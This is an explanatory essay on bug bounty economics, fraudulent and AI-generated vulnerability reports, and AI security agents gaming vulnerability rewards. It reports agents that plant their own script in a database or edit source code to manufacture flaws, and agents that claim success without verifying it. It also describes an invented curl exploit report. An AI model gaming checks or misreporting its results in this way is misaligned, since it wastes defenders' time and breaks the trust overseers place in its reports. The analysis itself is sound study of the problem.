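# What human bug bounty fraud predicts about AI agents gaming vulnerability rewards

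## How vulnerability rewards work and who can game them

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. A company publishes a list of the systems that researchers may test and the rewards it will pay. Large firms such as Google run their own programmes. Many others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which brings in the researchers and often does the first check of their reports. By May 2016, researchers had earned over $7.3 million through HackerOne for more than 20,000 flaws that companies fixed, according to *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016).

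For over a decade, some people have tried to collect bug bounties they hadn't earned by inventing findings, overstating them or submitting copied reports. AI systems now look for vulnerabilities too, and they also receive rewards of a kind. How well bounty programmes' experience with people predicts what these systems will do depends on exactly what each reward is given for and who receives it.

### One report, from discovery to payment

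Suppose a researcher tests a company's online shop and finds that the review box accepts a snippet of JavaScript, which then runs in the browser of every customer who opens the page. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a common flaw that can let an attacker act as the customer. The researcher will already have read the programme's rules, which state what is in scope. Following them matters for legal reasons as well as for the money. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) counts legal safe harbor among the things a programme gives a hacker.

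The reporter then writes up the flaw. Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* requires the original submission to include a full description, a proof of concept and complete replication steps. A proof of concept is an input, script or set of steps meant to show that a reported flaw is real. In this example, it could be the text of the malicious review and a screenshot of the pop-up it triggers. GitHub's *Raising the bar* also asks for a statement of what an attacker could actually achieve. All of this comes from the reporter, who writes the proof, chooses the conditions for it and describes the harm.

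Triage means checking that account for validity, novelty and severity before anyone gets paid. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes a service that programmes can buy, in which an AI system reviews each report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. If the system has enough information and confidence, it can close the report or ask for more detail by itself. Otherwise, human analysts validate the report, write up the steps to reproduce the problem, and suggest a severity and an award for the company to confirm. Elastic, a software company with a programme on HackerOne, estimates that triaging a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, while sending one takes almost no effort.

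The severity usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgments about a flaw, such as how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow, into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, used HackerOne data from the winter of 2018–19 and found average awards of $225 for low-severity flaws, $786 for medium, $2,610 for high and $7,924 for critical, so each step up roughly tripled the payment.

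The shop's engineers then change the code that displays reviews, the researcher may retest it, and the report closes as resolved. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, the researcher qualifies for a reward by being the first to alert the company to a previously unknown issue, provided the issue leads to a code or configuration change. Programmes differ on such details, but nearly all pay only the first valid report. Gal-Or and colleagues call this arrangement winner-take-all, because someone who finds the same flaw a day later, with equal skill, gets nothing. The rule spares the company from paying twice, but it also makes checking risky, because a rival may file while a careful reporter is still testing. Rao's *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* explains that the platform Cantina pays bounties to the first valid report, but in its time-limited competitions a finding's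 score doesn't depend on when it arrives.

Many reports never lead to a fix. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the ways in which a report can close, each with its effect on the reporter's reputation score:

| Outcome | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the company already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report's outcome |
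| Not applicable | The report contains no reproducible issue and shows no security impact | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

A reporter can submit a duplicate without copying anyone, because the label also covers separate submissions that a single fix resolves, and the reporter can't see the company's internal list of known problems. A vague claim carries little risk for the reporter. If they ignore a request for more information, HackerOne closes the report as informative after 30 days, with no loss of reputation. Laszka and colleagues use "invalid reports" for everything that is irrelevant, out of scope, not real or without security impact, and the term has the same meaning below.

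### Security agents and their three rewards

A security agent is an AI system that searches for, proves or reports flaws over many steps with little human direction. Its core is a language model that uses tools to read source code, run commands and send requests to the application, then checks the results and tries again. Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, gave one such agent the source code, a command line, test accounts and a browser, and set it to look for XSS in 50 open-source web applications with no flaws known to the researchers. It found 24 previously unreported flaws. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and receives any money it earns.

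In a bug bounty, the reward goes to the agent's operator, not the model. HackerOne formally admitted agents in February 2025. Under the terms its co-founder Michiel Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots*, operators collect the bounties and are responsible for what their agents do, and a human expert must confirm every finding before submission. Neither a paid report nor a rejected one changes the model unless the operator trains it on the results.

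Benchmarks reward submissions with a score rather than money. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scorer, a program that decides whether a submission earns credit. In CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, the scorer accepts an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched version. Developers advertise benchmark scores, and customers use them to choose models.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer assigns each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the higher-reward attempts more likely. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained its latest models partly in this way on security work, as its LLM-Core team describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The agent received a project and a description of a known bug, and had to construct an input that triggered the bug. The scorer accepted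 the input only if the crash matched the recorded one in type and location in the code. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and the trainers dropped any task on which all 16 attempts passed or all failed, since those attempts offered no contrast to learn from. A gap in a scorer yields undeserved points on a benchmark, but in training it also teaches the model to look for more of them.

Bounty verdicts can also become training rewards. In March 2026 Bugcrowd reported that some security firms appeared to be sending thin reports from several accounts and using the triage verdicts as reinforcement learning signals. If so, the human triagers were scoring someone's training without having agreed to it.

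### Error, carelessness, fraud and reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it a formal shape. Let r⋆(x, y) be the true value of response y to task x, and r̃(x, y) the reward that the evaluator actually pays. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

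and reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards responses that raise r̃ while lowering r⋆. For the online shop, r⋆ is the gain in its customers' safety and r̃ is whatever the triager's verdict pays. A genuine flaw does well on both. A convincing fake does well only on r̃.

This definition does not refer to a state of mind. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise judges cheating by AI models in evaluations by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That test is sensible for judging whether a score is meaningful, but it is less help in deciding whether an agent resembles a dishonest bounty hunter, because several different causes can produce the same bad report.

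Suppose the shop's review box is safe, but the company still receives reports of XSS in it. One reporter saw the snippet come back in the page and assumed it had run, when the browser had only displayed it as text. This is an honest mistake, and agents make it too. Lyu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reported success after fetching a page and finding its own snippet in the response, without opening a browser.

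Another reporter ran an automated scanner and forwarded its alerts without reading them. This is careless, but it can be rational. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, a hacker who earns money for valid reports and pays nothing for invalid ones does best by spending no time on checking. Fraud requires knowing that the report is false. The fraudster knows that the shop strips out scripts, but doctors a screenshot anyway and hopes a hurried triager will accept it.

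An agent can game a program that checks whether a script runs in a test browser. It can write its snippet straight into the shop's database, or edit the shop's source code to create the flaw, and then submit the result. The script runs, but no outside attacker could have done the same. Lyu and colleagues observed both moves in a preliminary study. When they tested an agent against a simple check of this kind, it claimed 111 flaws, of which 10 were real.

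These cases are not sharply distinct. Lyu and colleagues also count it as reward hacking when an agent logs in as administrator and uses a feature that deliberately lets administrators add their own HTML. A triager who got that report from a beginner would probably assume the beginner had misunderstood who the attacker is supposed to be. Platforms mostly avoid deciding which case they have by judging the text of the report. Cantina's *What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?* separates findings that are simply incorrect from spam, for which the sender can lose reputation and a deposit, but a well-written fabrication can easily pass for a mistake. Agents in principle leave better evidence, because the write to the database would appear in the log of their commands. But the operator or the laboratory holds that log, and the triager usually never sees it.

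For this reason, most of the AI-written junk that has flooded bounty queues is evidence about how people behave. Bugcrowd traced its surge to firms training AI systems on live targets, novices forwarding what their tools produced, and pipelines submitting in bulk. A language model may well have invented the flaw in such a report, but a person chose to send it unchecked or built the pipeline that did. The *Community Code of Conduct* of Intigriti, another bounty platform, requires anyone who uses AI to verify the finding personally and holds them responsible for its accuracy. A case is evidence about an agent's own conduct only if the agent chose the steps that earned the reward and a record of those steps survives. Such cases come mainly from experiments, benchmarks and training runs.

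### When the human record predicts what agents do

Lessons from human bug bounty fraud can apply to agents even if people and agents have different motives, as long as both face the same reward rule and the same gap between what the reporter claims and what anyone checks. If a triager looks only for a pop-up, a person or an agent can earn the bounty by planting one. People find such loopholes because they want money, and a trained model finds them because training reinforced whatever scored well. The human record should therefore be a fairly good guide to where the loopholes are. It is a weaker guide to how often agents will use them or which penalties will stop them, because agents differ from human reporters in at least four ways.

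HackerOne and Bugcrowd each allow a person a single account and hold that person responsible for all activity on it. Nobody can sue or fine a model, so a ban or a lawsuit affects an agent's conduct only if the operator responds by changing the instructions, replacing the model or switching it off. An honest operator may not know that anything needs changing.

Agents also lack a lasting identity. Losing five reputation points matters to a human researcher who will later want an invitation to a private programme. But an operator can run many copies of an agent at once, or put a new model behind an old account, so that the account's history reflects a model it no longer uses. In benchmarks and training, each attempt usually starts with no history.

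Then there is cost, where the model of Laszka and colleagues gives a definite prediction. Let D(t) be the number of suspected flaws that a hacker finds in t hours, Φ the fraction of them that are real, b the average bounty and W the value of an hour of the hacker's time. With no policy against invalid reports, the hacker checks nothing and goes on searching until

D′(t) = W / (b·Φ),

the point at which another hour's expected bounty is worth no more than the hour. The programme then receives (1 − Φ)·D(t) invalid reports. For an agent, W shrinks to little more than the price of computing. Because returns to searching diminish, a lower W means a longer search and more reports, valid and invalid alike. It also brings in worse reporters. A hacker takes part only if D′(0) exceeds W / (b·Φ), so a person who is right one time in a hundred will probably give up, while an agent with the same record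 may still turn a profit. Computing does cost something. The agent in *RECEIPT* had a budget of $20 per application, which comes to at most about $42 for each new flaw it found, well below even the average low-severity award in the data of Walshe and Simpson.

Of the differences between AI agents and human fraudsters, training on the outcome has the least human precedent. A fraudster learns from a handful of verdicts, whereas reinforcement learning applies the same rule to thousands of attempts and builds the result into the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that they exploited loopholes at rates of 0.6% and 13.9% respectively. The difference is large, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the survey treats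 it as only suggestive. Training can also discourage cheating. When Xiaomi's grader confirmed that an attempt had cheated, it set that attempt's reward to zero before the model learned from it. A bounty programme can refuse to pay a fraudster, but it has no comparable way to make the next attempt less likely.

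## Why reporters submit findings they have not checked

In 2016, Laszka and colleagues published an economic model of how a bounty programme can fill up with invalid reports even when nobody is lying.

### The 2016 model

A hacker who has spent t hours finding D(t) suspected flaws, a fraction Φ of them real, can spend v more hours checking. That settles I(v) of the suspicions one way or the other, starting with the easiest. Suspicions that fail the check go in the bin. The hacker submits all the rest, including everything still unchecked, so the programme receives

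valid reports = Φ·D(t)

invalid reports = (1 − Φ)·(D(t) − I(v)).

The checking time v does not appear in the first line. A real flaw stays real whether or not the hacker confirms it, and the model assumes that the programme pays for it either way. With an average bounty of b and an hour worth W, the hacker's gain is

U = b·Φ·D(t) − W·(t + v).

Here v only adds cost, so the best checking time is zero. With v = 0, the gain peaks where its derivative with respect to t is zero:

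b·Φ·D′(t) − W = 0, or D′(t) = W / (b·Φ).

These two results make up the paper's Proposition 1, which holds as long as the programme has no policy against invalid reports.

The programme's side of the ledger looks different. Each report costs it C to process, and a valid one is worth V, so its gain is

(V − b)·Φ·D(t) − C·(valid reports + invalid reports).

Every invalid report that a check would have stopped costs the programme C, and the hacker bears none of that cost.

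There is some support for the model's further assumption that returns to searching diminish. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that the rate of rewarded discoveries across 35 public HackerOne programmes fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. Twitter's programme was an exception, with an almost constant rate. The figures also describe crowds of researchers over many weeks, not one hacker's hours.

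### What happens when an hour gets cheaper

As an invented example, let D(t) = 20 ln(1 + t), Φ = 0.1 and b = $1,000. Someone whose time is worth $50 an hour stops searching after 39 hours, when the rate of new reports, 20/(1 + t), falls to 50/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.5 an hour. By then they have found 20 ln 40, or about 74, reports. About seven are real, and they earn roughly $7,400 for time worth $1,950.

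Suppose that checking a finding takes 15 minutes. Checking all 74 would take this person about 18 more hours, worth some $920, and would not change the bounties. The programme would receive 66 fewer invalid reports, saving 33 to 66 hours of work at Elastic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time per report. The checks would therefore save more labour than they used, but the only person in a position to do them would gain nothing.

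If an agent that costs $1 an hour replaces the person, the search continues until 20/(1 + t) = 0.01, which takes 1,999 hours. It produces 20 ln 2,000, or about 152, reports, of which 15 are real. The valid share is still 10%, but the triage load doubles, from 37–74 hours to 76–152 hours.

The model predicts the direction of the change in the number of reports much better than its size. The doubling depends on the logarithm. If the rate of discovery fell as 1/t^0.4, total discoveries would grow as t^0.6, and the same fiftyfold fall in W would multiply the number of reports by about 350. The example also covers only one programme. A person can search one at a time, while an operator can run copies of an agent on every programme on a platform.

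The valid share stays constant only if the reporters stay the same. Laszka and colleagues allow for several types of hacker, each with its own Φ, and real reporters do differ greatly. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* reported that half of the platform's remaining noise came from 10% of its hackers. The example can therefore include a second reporter, who is right once in 500 times. At $50 an hour this reporter stays away, because W/(b·Φ) is 25 and searching yields suspicions at a rate of only 20 an hour even in the first hour. At $1 an hour the same reporter sends 74 reports, probably none of them valid. The programme now receives 226 reports, and just under 7% are valid.

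A programme could respond by cutting its bounty, since hackers in the model care only about the ratio of W to b. A bounty of $20 would bring the agent back down to 74 reports, but it would also drive away the person whose time is worth $50 an hour, because even the first hour would no longer be worthwhile.

### When checking pays

Plenty of people do check their findings, so the model must leave something out. One omission that matters especially for AI is the effort of writing up an unchecked finding. Laszka and colleagues count writing a good report as part of checking, so in their model sending an unchecked finding takes no effort.

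Let k be the cost of checking a finding and s the cost of writing a report. Let c be whatever an invalid report costs its sender afterwards, such as the five reputation points that HackerOne deducts for a "not applicable" verdict. A reporter who doesn't check pays s for every finding, and c as well for each one that turns out to be false. A reporter who checks pays k for every finding, but writes up only the real ones. Checking is therefore the cheaper course when

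k < (1 − Φ)·(s + c).

For the same illustrative person, with Φ = 0.1 and no penalty, a 15-minute check costs $12.50 and an hour of writing costs $50, so the right-hand side is $45. This person checks first, just to avoid writing 66 pointless reports. If a language model can write each report for ten cents, the right-hand side drops to nine cents, and the person no longer has a financial reason to check, even though their skills and scruples haven't changed.

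But cheap computing also makes checking cheaper. If an agent can do the 15-minute check at $1 an hour, k falls to 25 cents. That is still more than nine cents, but a $1 penalty per invalid report would raise the right-hand side to 99 cents and make checking worthwhile. Accuracy thresholds and submission fees both raise c. The cheaper check helps only if it is sound, and it may not be, since Claude Code tends to report XSS without opening a browser.

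It matters, then, whether writing reports or checking them becomes easy first. Writing did, according to Bugcrowd's *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, which describes reports whose writers trusted the language model more than the evidence. In *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis (2026) argues that once submitting a report takes almost no effort, the sender cares much less whether it is valid. Ellis adds that plausible reports take the most time to handle, since a skilled person needs an hour to rule one out.

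Paying only for the first valid report also encourages reporters to skip the check. If a rival has a 5% chance of filing during the check, the delay costs an expected 0.05 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $5 per finding. For a person, this adds to the $12.50 cost of checking, while for an agent it would be the larger part of the cost, unless the agent checks so fast that the risk shrinks too.

Some reporters seem never to have thought about the burden on triagers. Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice-president of operations, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that many researchers didn't know how their submissions affected programme teams, and adjusted once they found out. The model leaves this out because its hackers respond only to money and time. Telling reporters about the burden is also a remedy for people, and a pipeline that submits in bulk will continue until its operator reads the message and changes the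 pipeline.

### When inventing a report pays

A reporter can also skip the search and make something up. An invented report costs s to write and has some chance p of getting past triage, so ignoring penalties it pays when

p·b > s.

With a $1,000 bounty and an hour of writing at $50, inventing a finding is profitable only if it succeeds more than once in 20 attempts. If each report costs ten cents, more than once in 10,000 is enough. Diminishing returns don't protect the programme, because a hacker can keep inventing findings after running out of suspicious behaviour to report. The limits on supply are the chance of success, p, which should fall as triagers learn to recognise the pattern, and any penalty the programme can impose.

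Returns per report can be very low. Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) describes the platform's most prolific reporter, who sent 1,094 submissions in about 16 months. Customers accepted 4% of them and paid an average of $20.54 for each valid one, which comes to roughly $900, or 82 cents per submission. Bugcrowd called this a shotgun approach and suspected that the reporter valued notoriety more than rewards. The figures give no evidence that the reporter invented findings rather than submitting unchecked guesses, but the economics are the same either way. A person could hardly live on 82 cents a report, whereas an operator who spent ten cents on each would have made a profit of about $790.

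Some senders benefit even from a rejection. Bugcrowd suspected some firms of using triage verdicts as training signals, and those firms would learn something from every report marked "invalid". If a verdict is worth r to the sender, the condition becomes p·b + r > s, which can hold even when p, the chance of payment, is zero.

### Platform figures before and after the AI surge

Invalid reports were common when people wrote all of them. Laszka and colleagues cite shares of 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programmes between January 2013 and June 2015, and 54% for HackerOne before it began to act against them. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) gives nearly the same figure. At the outset, 14% of reports led to a fix and another 33% were accurate but redundant or not worth fixing, which leaves 53% invalid. According to the same post, only 4%, 5% and 7% of reports were useful in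 the programmes that GitHub, Facebook and Google ran for themselves. Unchecked output from tools was already part of the problem. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined the rules of 111 programmes and found that many forbade or limited automated scanning, partly because of the false positives it produced.

HackerOne co-founder Rice (2026) reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the company received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, while the share of valid, exploitable vulnerabilities held steady at about 25%. Valid findings therefore rose from roughly 6,700 in March 2025 to 11,700 in March 2026, and other submissions rose from about 20,000 to 35,000. This is close to what the model predicts when W falls and the mix of reporters stays the same.

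A steady share could also result from worse reporters coming in while better ones improved. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32% of HackerOne's validated findings, up from 26–28%, which suggests that some reporters were getting better. Rice credits skilled researchers who use AI to do more of what they already did well. HackerOne sells triage, so it has an interest in saying that the flood of reports is worth sorting, but the figures are consistent with that claim.

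Volume kept growing after that, and in the third quarter it was 130% higher than a year before. Lee reports that the signal-to-noise ratio was improving. By then HackerOne required reporters to verify their identity, and its AI agents were closing clear-cut reports automatically, so those months can't test a model of a programme without any policy. Even the March figure is an imperfect test, because HackerOne already penalised invalid reports through its reputation scores.

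The average payment per valid finding may also be falling. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), the chief executive says that payments to researchers rose by 26% in the first half of 2026. If valid findings grew over those six months as fast as they did in March, the average payment fell by more than a quarter. In the model, that would partly offset the effect of cheaper searching.

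Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or low-quality AI output. Bugcrowd's own account, however, says that its triage queue grew by 334%, and a queue can grow much faster than the number of submissions. If a team clears 100 reports a day and has 200 waiting, its queue will quadruple in three weeks if arrivals rise to just 130 a day. The increase is therefore good evidence that triage was failing to keep up, but weaker evidence of how much submissions rose. The poor quality does fit the prediction that worse reporters join in as reports become easier to produce.

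Microsoft, by contrast, saw the quality of reports improve. Ellis relays figures from a talk about the company's queue, which had grown tenfold to around 10,000 submissions a month. The share with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and then fell to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue doesn't exist, so 24% of 10,000 still means at least 2,400 hours a month, the full working time of about 15 engineers. At the earlier volume of 1,000 reports a month, a 42% share would have taken only 420 hours at an hour each. The model treats Φ as fixed, so it can't produce this improvement in quality. Better tools, better filtering before submission or a change in who was reporting could each explain it.

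These percentages do not measure the same thing, and it would be a mistake to line them up as a trend:

| Figure | What it counts | Where duplicates go |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, 2013–15: 34.5% invalid | Out-of-scope or unreproducible reports to public programmes | Into their own category, 39.5% of the total |
| HackerOne, early baseline: 53% invalid | Reports closed as "not applicable" or spam | Into the invalid share only if the original report was invalid |
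| Rice, March 2026: 25% valid | "Valid, exploitable" vulnerabilities | Presumably into the other 75% |
| Ellis on Microsoft, 2026: 24% "nothing to fix" | Reports that call for no fix | Presumably outside the 24%, since the flaw is real |

HackerOne's queue, where 25% of reports were valid, could therefore be fairly similar to Microsoft's, where 24% had nothing to fix, if duplicates and minor problems make up the rest. Even one platform's figure can change with the counting method. eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* reports that 14,857 of Bugcrowd's 32,437 submissions up to March 2015 were invalid. That is 46%, well above the 34.5% that Bugcrowd published for public programmes a few months later.

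### Reports without a bounty

If b is zero, searching earns nothing, so the model predicts that no reports will arrive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, came close to testing this prediction. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports they received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, and in March it resumed taking reports through HackerOne, without paying for them.

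Stenberg's follow-up blog post, *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), reports that by late April submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. Yet 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at or above the 2024 level, and more of the rest described real bugs that weren't security flaws.

The model's prediction about volume is clearly wrong here. That is perhaps less surprising than it looks, since about half of the programmes in the 2018 study by Laszka and colleagues also paid no money. Reputation, practice and the hope of a job can all replace b, and an AI company may want a well-known project to confirm that its tool works.

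The recovery in quality is harder to interpret. Ending the bounty should have discouraged people who only wanted money, but Lee also dates the release of more advanced AI models to that same February. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain. But Computing notes that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty programme in April, citing a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Better tools may have raised Φ for reporters who used them carefully, while Nextcloud's bounties kept attracting reporters who didn't. Two projects are too few to settle this, particularly as they differ in much more than whether they pay.

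## Fabricated findings

People can report invented flaws even to companies that have no bounty programme. From mid-2020, small businesses that had never offered a reward began getting emails from strangers who said they had found a vulnerability and hoped for payment. The security professionals Michael Argast and Chester Wisniewski coined the term "beg bounty" for such requests. The emails began more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so they show what people could do with a template and a free scanner.

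### Beg bounties and borrowed scanner output

Wisniewski examined several of these emails in Sophos' *Have a domain name?* (2021). The senders had run an automated scan, pasted the results into a template and emailed it to an address on the company's website. One reported a vulnerability in the website, but the scan had only found a missing DMARC record. DMARC helps mail servers reject forged email, so the missing record is at most a minor weakness in the company's email setup. Another sender quoted prices of $150 to $2,000 per bug. A few emails described real flaws that anyone could find with free tools, but Wisniewski thought none was worth paying for.

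Sophos' follow-up, *Beg bounty hunting*, describes even weaker claims. One sender objected to a site having a robots.txt file, which is a public file that lists the pages search engines should skip. Another sent a French media company a standard report from a free encryption test, then asked for $100–150 before revealing more bugs. Senders commonly ask for money first, so the recipient has to pay before anyone can check the claim.

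Scanners also produce findings that their users can't tell are false. Troy Hunt's *Beg Bounties* (2021) describes a request for money over security headers supposedly missing from Have I Been Pwned, his free service for looking up leaked accounts. The site had the headers, but the scanner had graded an anti-bot page instead.

Other people have manufactured the evidence. *Intigriti insights into latest beg bounty scam* (Barlow, 2025) describes a user who looked for companies whose online helpdesk worked without a login. The user opened a ticket, attached sensitive material such as a passport scan, and submitted the attachment's URL to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. Then the user reported the "leak" to the company and requested payment. The document was exposed, but only because the reporter had exposed it. The agent that Lyu and colleagues caught writing its own snippet into a shop's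 database used much the same trick.

Programmes that did pay bounties also received many junk reports. Stenberg wrote in spring 2022 that only 17 of the 129 reports curl had received in two years described real vulnerabilities, and that the team could dismiss most of the others fairly quickly. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) describes "luck seekers" who searched the source code for suspicious patterns, or ran a basic scanner, and submitted whatever came up. By then curl had received 415 reports, of which 274 described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. Stenberg compared the worst to stupid spam, which is annoying but quick to delete.

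### Report 3125832

On May 4, 2025, a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025). It concerns HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, which carries several streams of data over one connection. According to evilginx, a malicious server could declare that streams 3 and 7 depended on each other, which would make curl 8.13.0 call the same function repeatedly until it crashed, and might let the attacker run code. Evilginx rated the flaw's severity as high.

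The report contains nearly everything that a programme asks for, including code for the malicious server, a patch for the Python library it runs on, a list of commands that should reproduce the crash, and advice on defence. One processor register supposedly holds the value 0x4141414141414141, the hexadecimal code for eight letter As, and the malicious server sends long runs of As. Anyone who has taken a course on memory corruption would recognise this as a standard sign that an attacker's data has ended up where it shouldn't be.

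Much of the software described in the report does not exist. The crash supposedly happens in a function named ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. curl can use the ngtcp2 library, but the library handles only the transport layer beneath HTTP/3 and has no such function. The server also could not have created circular dependencies between streams, because HTTP/3 dropped the HTTP/2 scheme that let streams depend on one another. The patch identifies two versions of a file by the hashes 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which step through the digits and letters almost in order, whereas real hashes look random. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", as what the reader should see rather than what evilginx had seen.

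*AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025) quotes the security researcher Harry Sintonen on what was wrong with the report. Its steps were too vague for the curl team to reproduce anything, and the functions it named didn't exist. When the team asked about this, evilginx referred to older or newer versions of the components and cited commit hashes that didn't exist either. Evilginx then closed the report as "not applicable", which doesn't lower a reporter's reputation when the reporter does it, and the curl project made the report public.

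Gooding treats the report as deliberate fraud. The invented answers are consistent with that, but the reporter could also have pasted the team's questions into a chatbot and believed the replies. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, lists this report among 21 examples of AI slop, but thinks many such reporters believe they are helping.

Sintonen also alleges that other organisations had paid the same account for similar reports because paying was cheaper than hiring an expert to analyse them. Gooding names no such organisation and gives no sum, so this is unconfirmed, but the economics are plausible. Stenberg says that each report occupies three or four members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of expert work. At, say, $150 an hour, a company could spend up to $1,800 to avoid a $500 bounty. Paying may still cost more in the end,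 since Sophos heard of one organisation that started by paying $500 and soon faced demands for $5,000.

Curl was a bad target for fabricated reports because its maintainers know the code and can look up a function in seconds. A company that runs curl inside a product, without anyone who knows how it works, can judge a report only by how professional it looks. Language models removed the clumsy writing that used to reveal bad reports, which made them harder to detect even for experts. In December 2023, Stenberg received a neat report of a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code, with a proposed fix, from someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne. He spent 19 minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, asked repeated questions, and did not close the report until that afternoon.

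### How a model comes to report a flaw that is not there

Models often report false vulnerabilities because they have seen too little of the program. For example, a function might copy a customer's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. On its own, this looks like a buffer overflow, but there is no flaw if every part of the program that calls the function has already rejected long names. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) cites earlier research that found models often mistake a missing boundary check for a vulnerability.

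A model can also fill the gap with something untrue. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that an invented code location or precondition can turn harmless code into a misleading report. In the example, the model might assume a second caller that passes names straight through. The rest of its reasoning could be sound, so the error would be hard to spot without reading the code.

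Models also invent reasons to dismiss real flaws. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 had to separate real flaws from a scanner's false alarms. It wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%), in some cases perhaps because it inferred protections that did not exist. An eagerness to find flaws therefore does not fully explain why models fabricate.

Having more models check a finding may not help, because they may all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used teams of agents to look for flaws in security software and other agents to try to refute the results. The agents mistakenly reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A program with this flaw responds differently depending on whether a tampered message decrypts to the right format, and an attacker can use those differences to work out the secret. More than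 80 agents took part in the campaign, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed the finding.

Only the original message yields the real encryption key, but the agents had all assumed that any correctly formatted message would. A tampered message with the right format yields a wrong key, which fails a later integrity check, so from outside the message looks the same as a badly formatted one. A separate agent with no knowledge of the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so there was no oracle.

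An agent can run a command and still be wrong about what the result shows. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, a company that builds security agents, gives an example in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat conference. An agent was trying to show that it could read the password file on a target's server, but it misplaced quotation marks in its command, which can cause part of a command to run locally instead of on the target. The agent read the password file on its own machine and took this for success. The output was a real password file, and these files look similar on any Linux computer.

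Agarwal reports a similar mistake in a test of wolfSSL, another encryption library. The proof of concept was supposed to detect a secret value leaking from the library, but it detected a value that it had computed itself. Curl received two reports in one week whose reproduction code did not use curl at all, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*. In each case, the code could have run exactly as its author intended and still revealed nothing about the target. The OpenSSL test worked because it compared cases that should have behaved differently if the flaw was real. An agent that designs its own test, runs it and interprets the output can make the same wrong assumption at all three stages. (Some agents also deceive a validator, which is a separate problem.)

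### Measured error rates

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source Python applications in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Its researchers reviewed more than 400 findings and judged 86% of those from Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, and 82% of those from OpenAI's Codex, running o4-mini, to be wrong. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, but someone had to review roughly 330 findings to identify them.

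Newer models were far more precise on a later Semgrep benchmark. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* reports that 71% of Claude Opus 4.8's findings and 69% of GPT-5.5's were correct, each with a guided prompt. The gap between the two Semgrep results isn't an exact measure of progress, because they come from different tests and the company was promoting its own product in the later one. Opus 4.8 also found only 12.6% of the known flaws.

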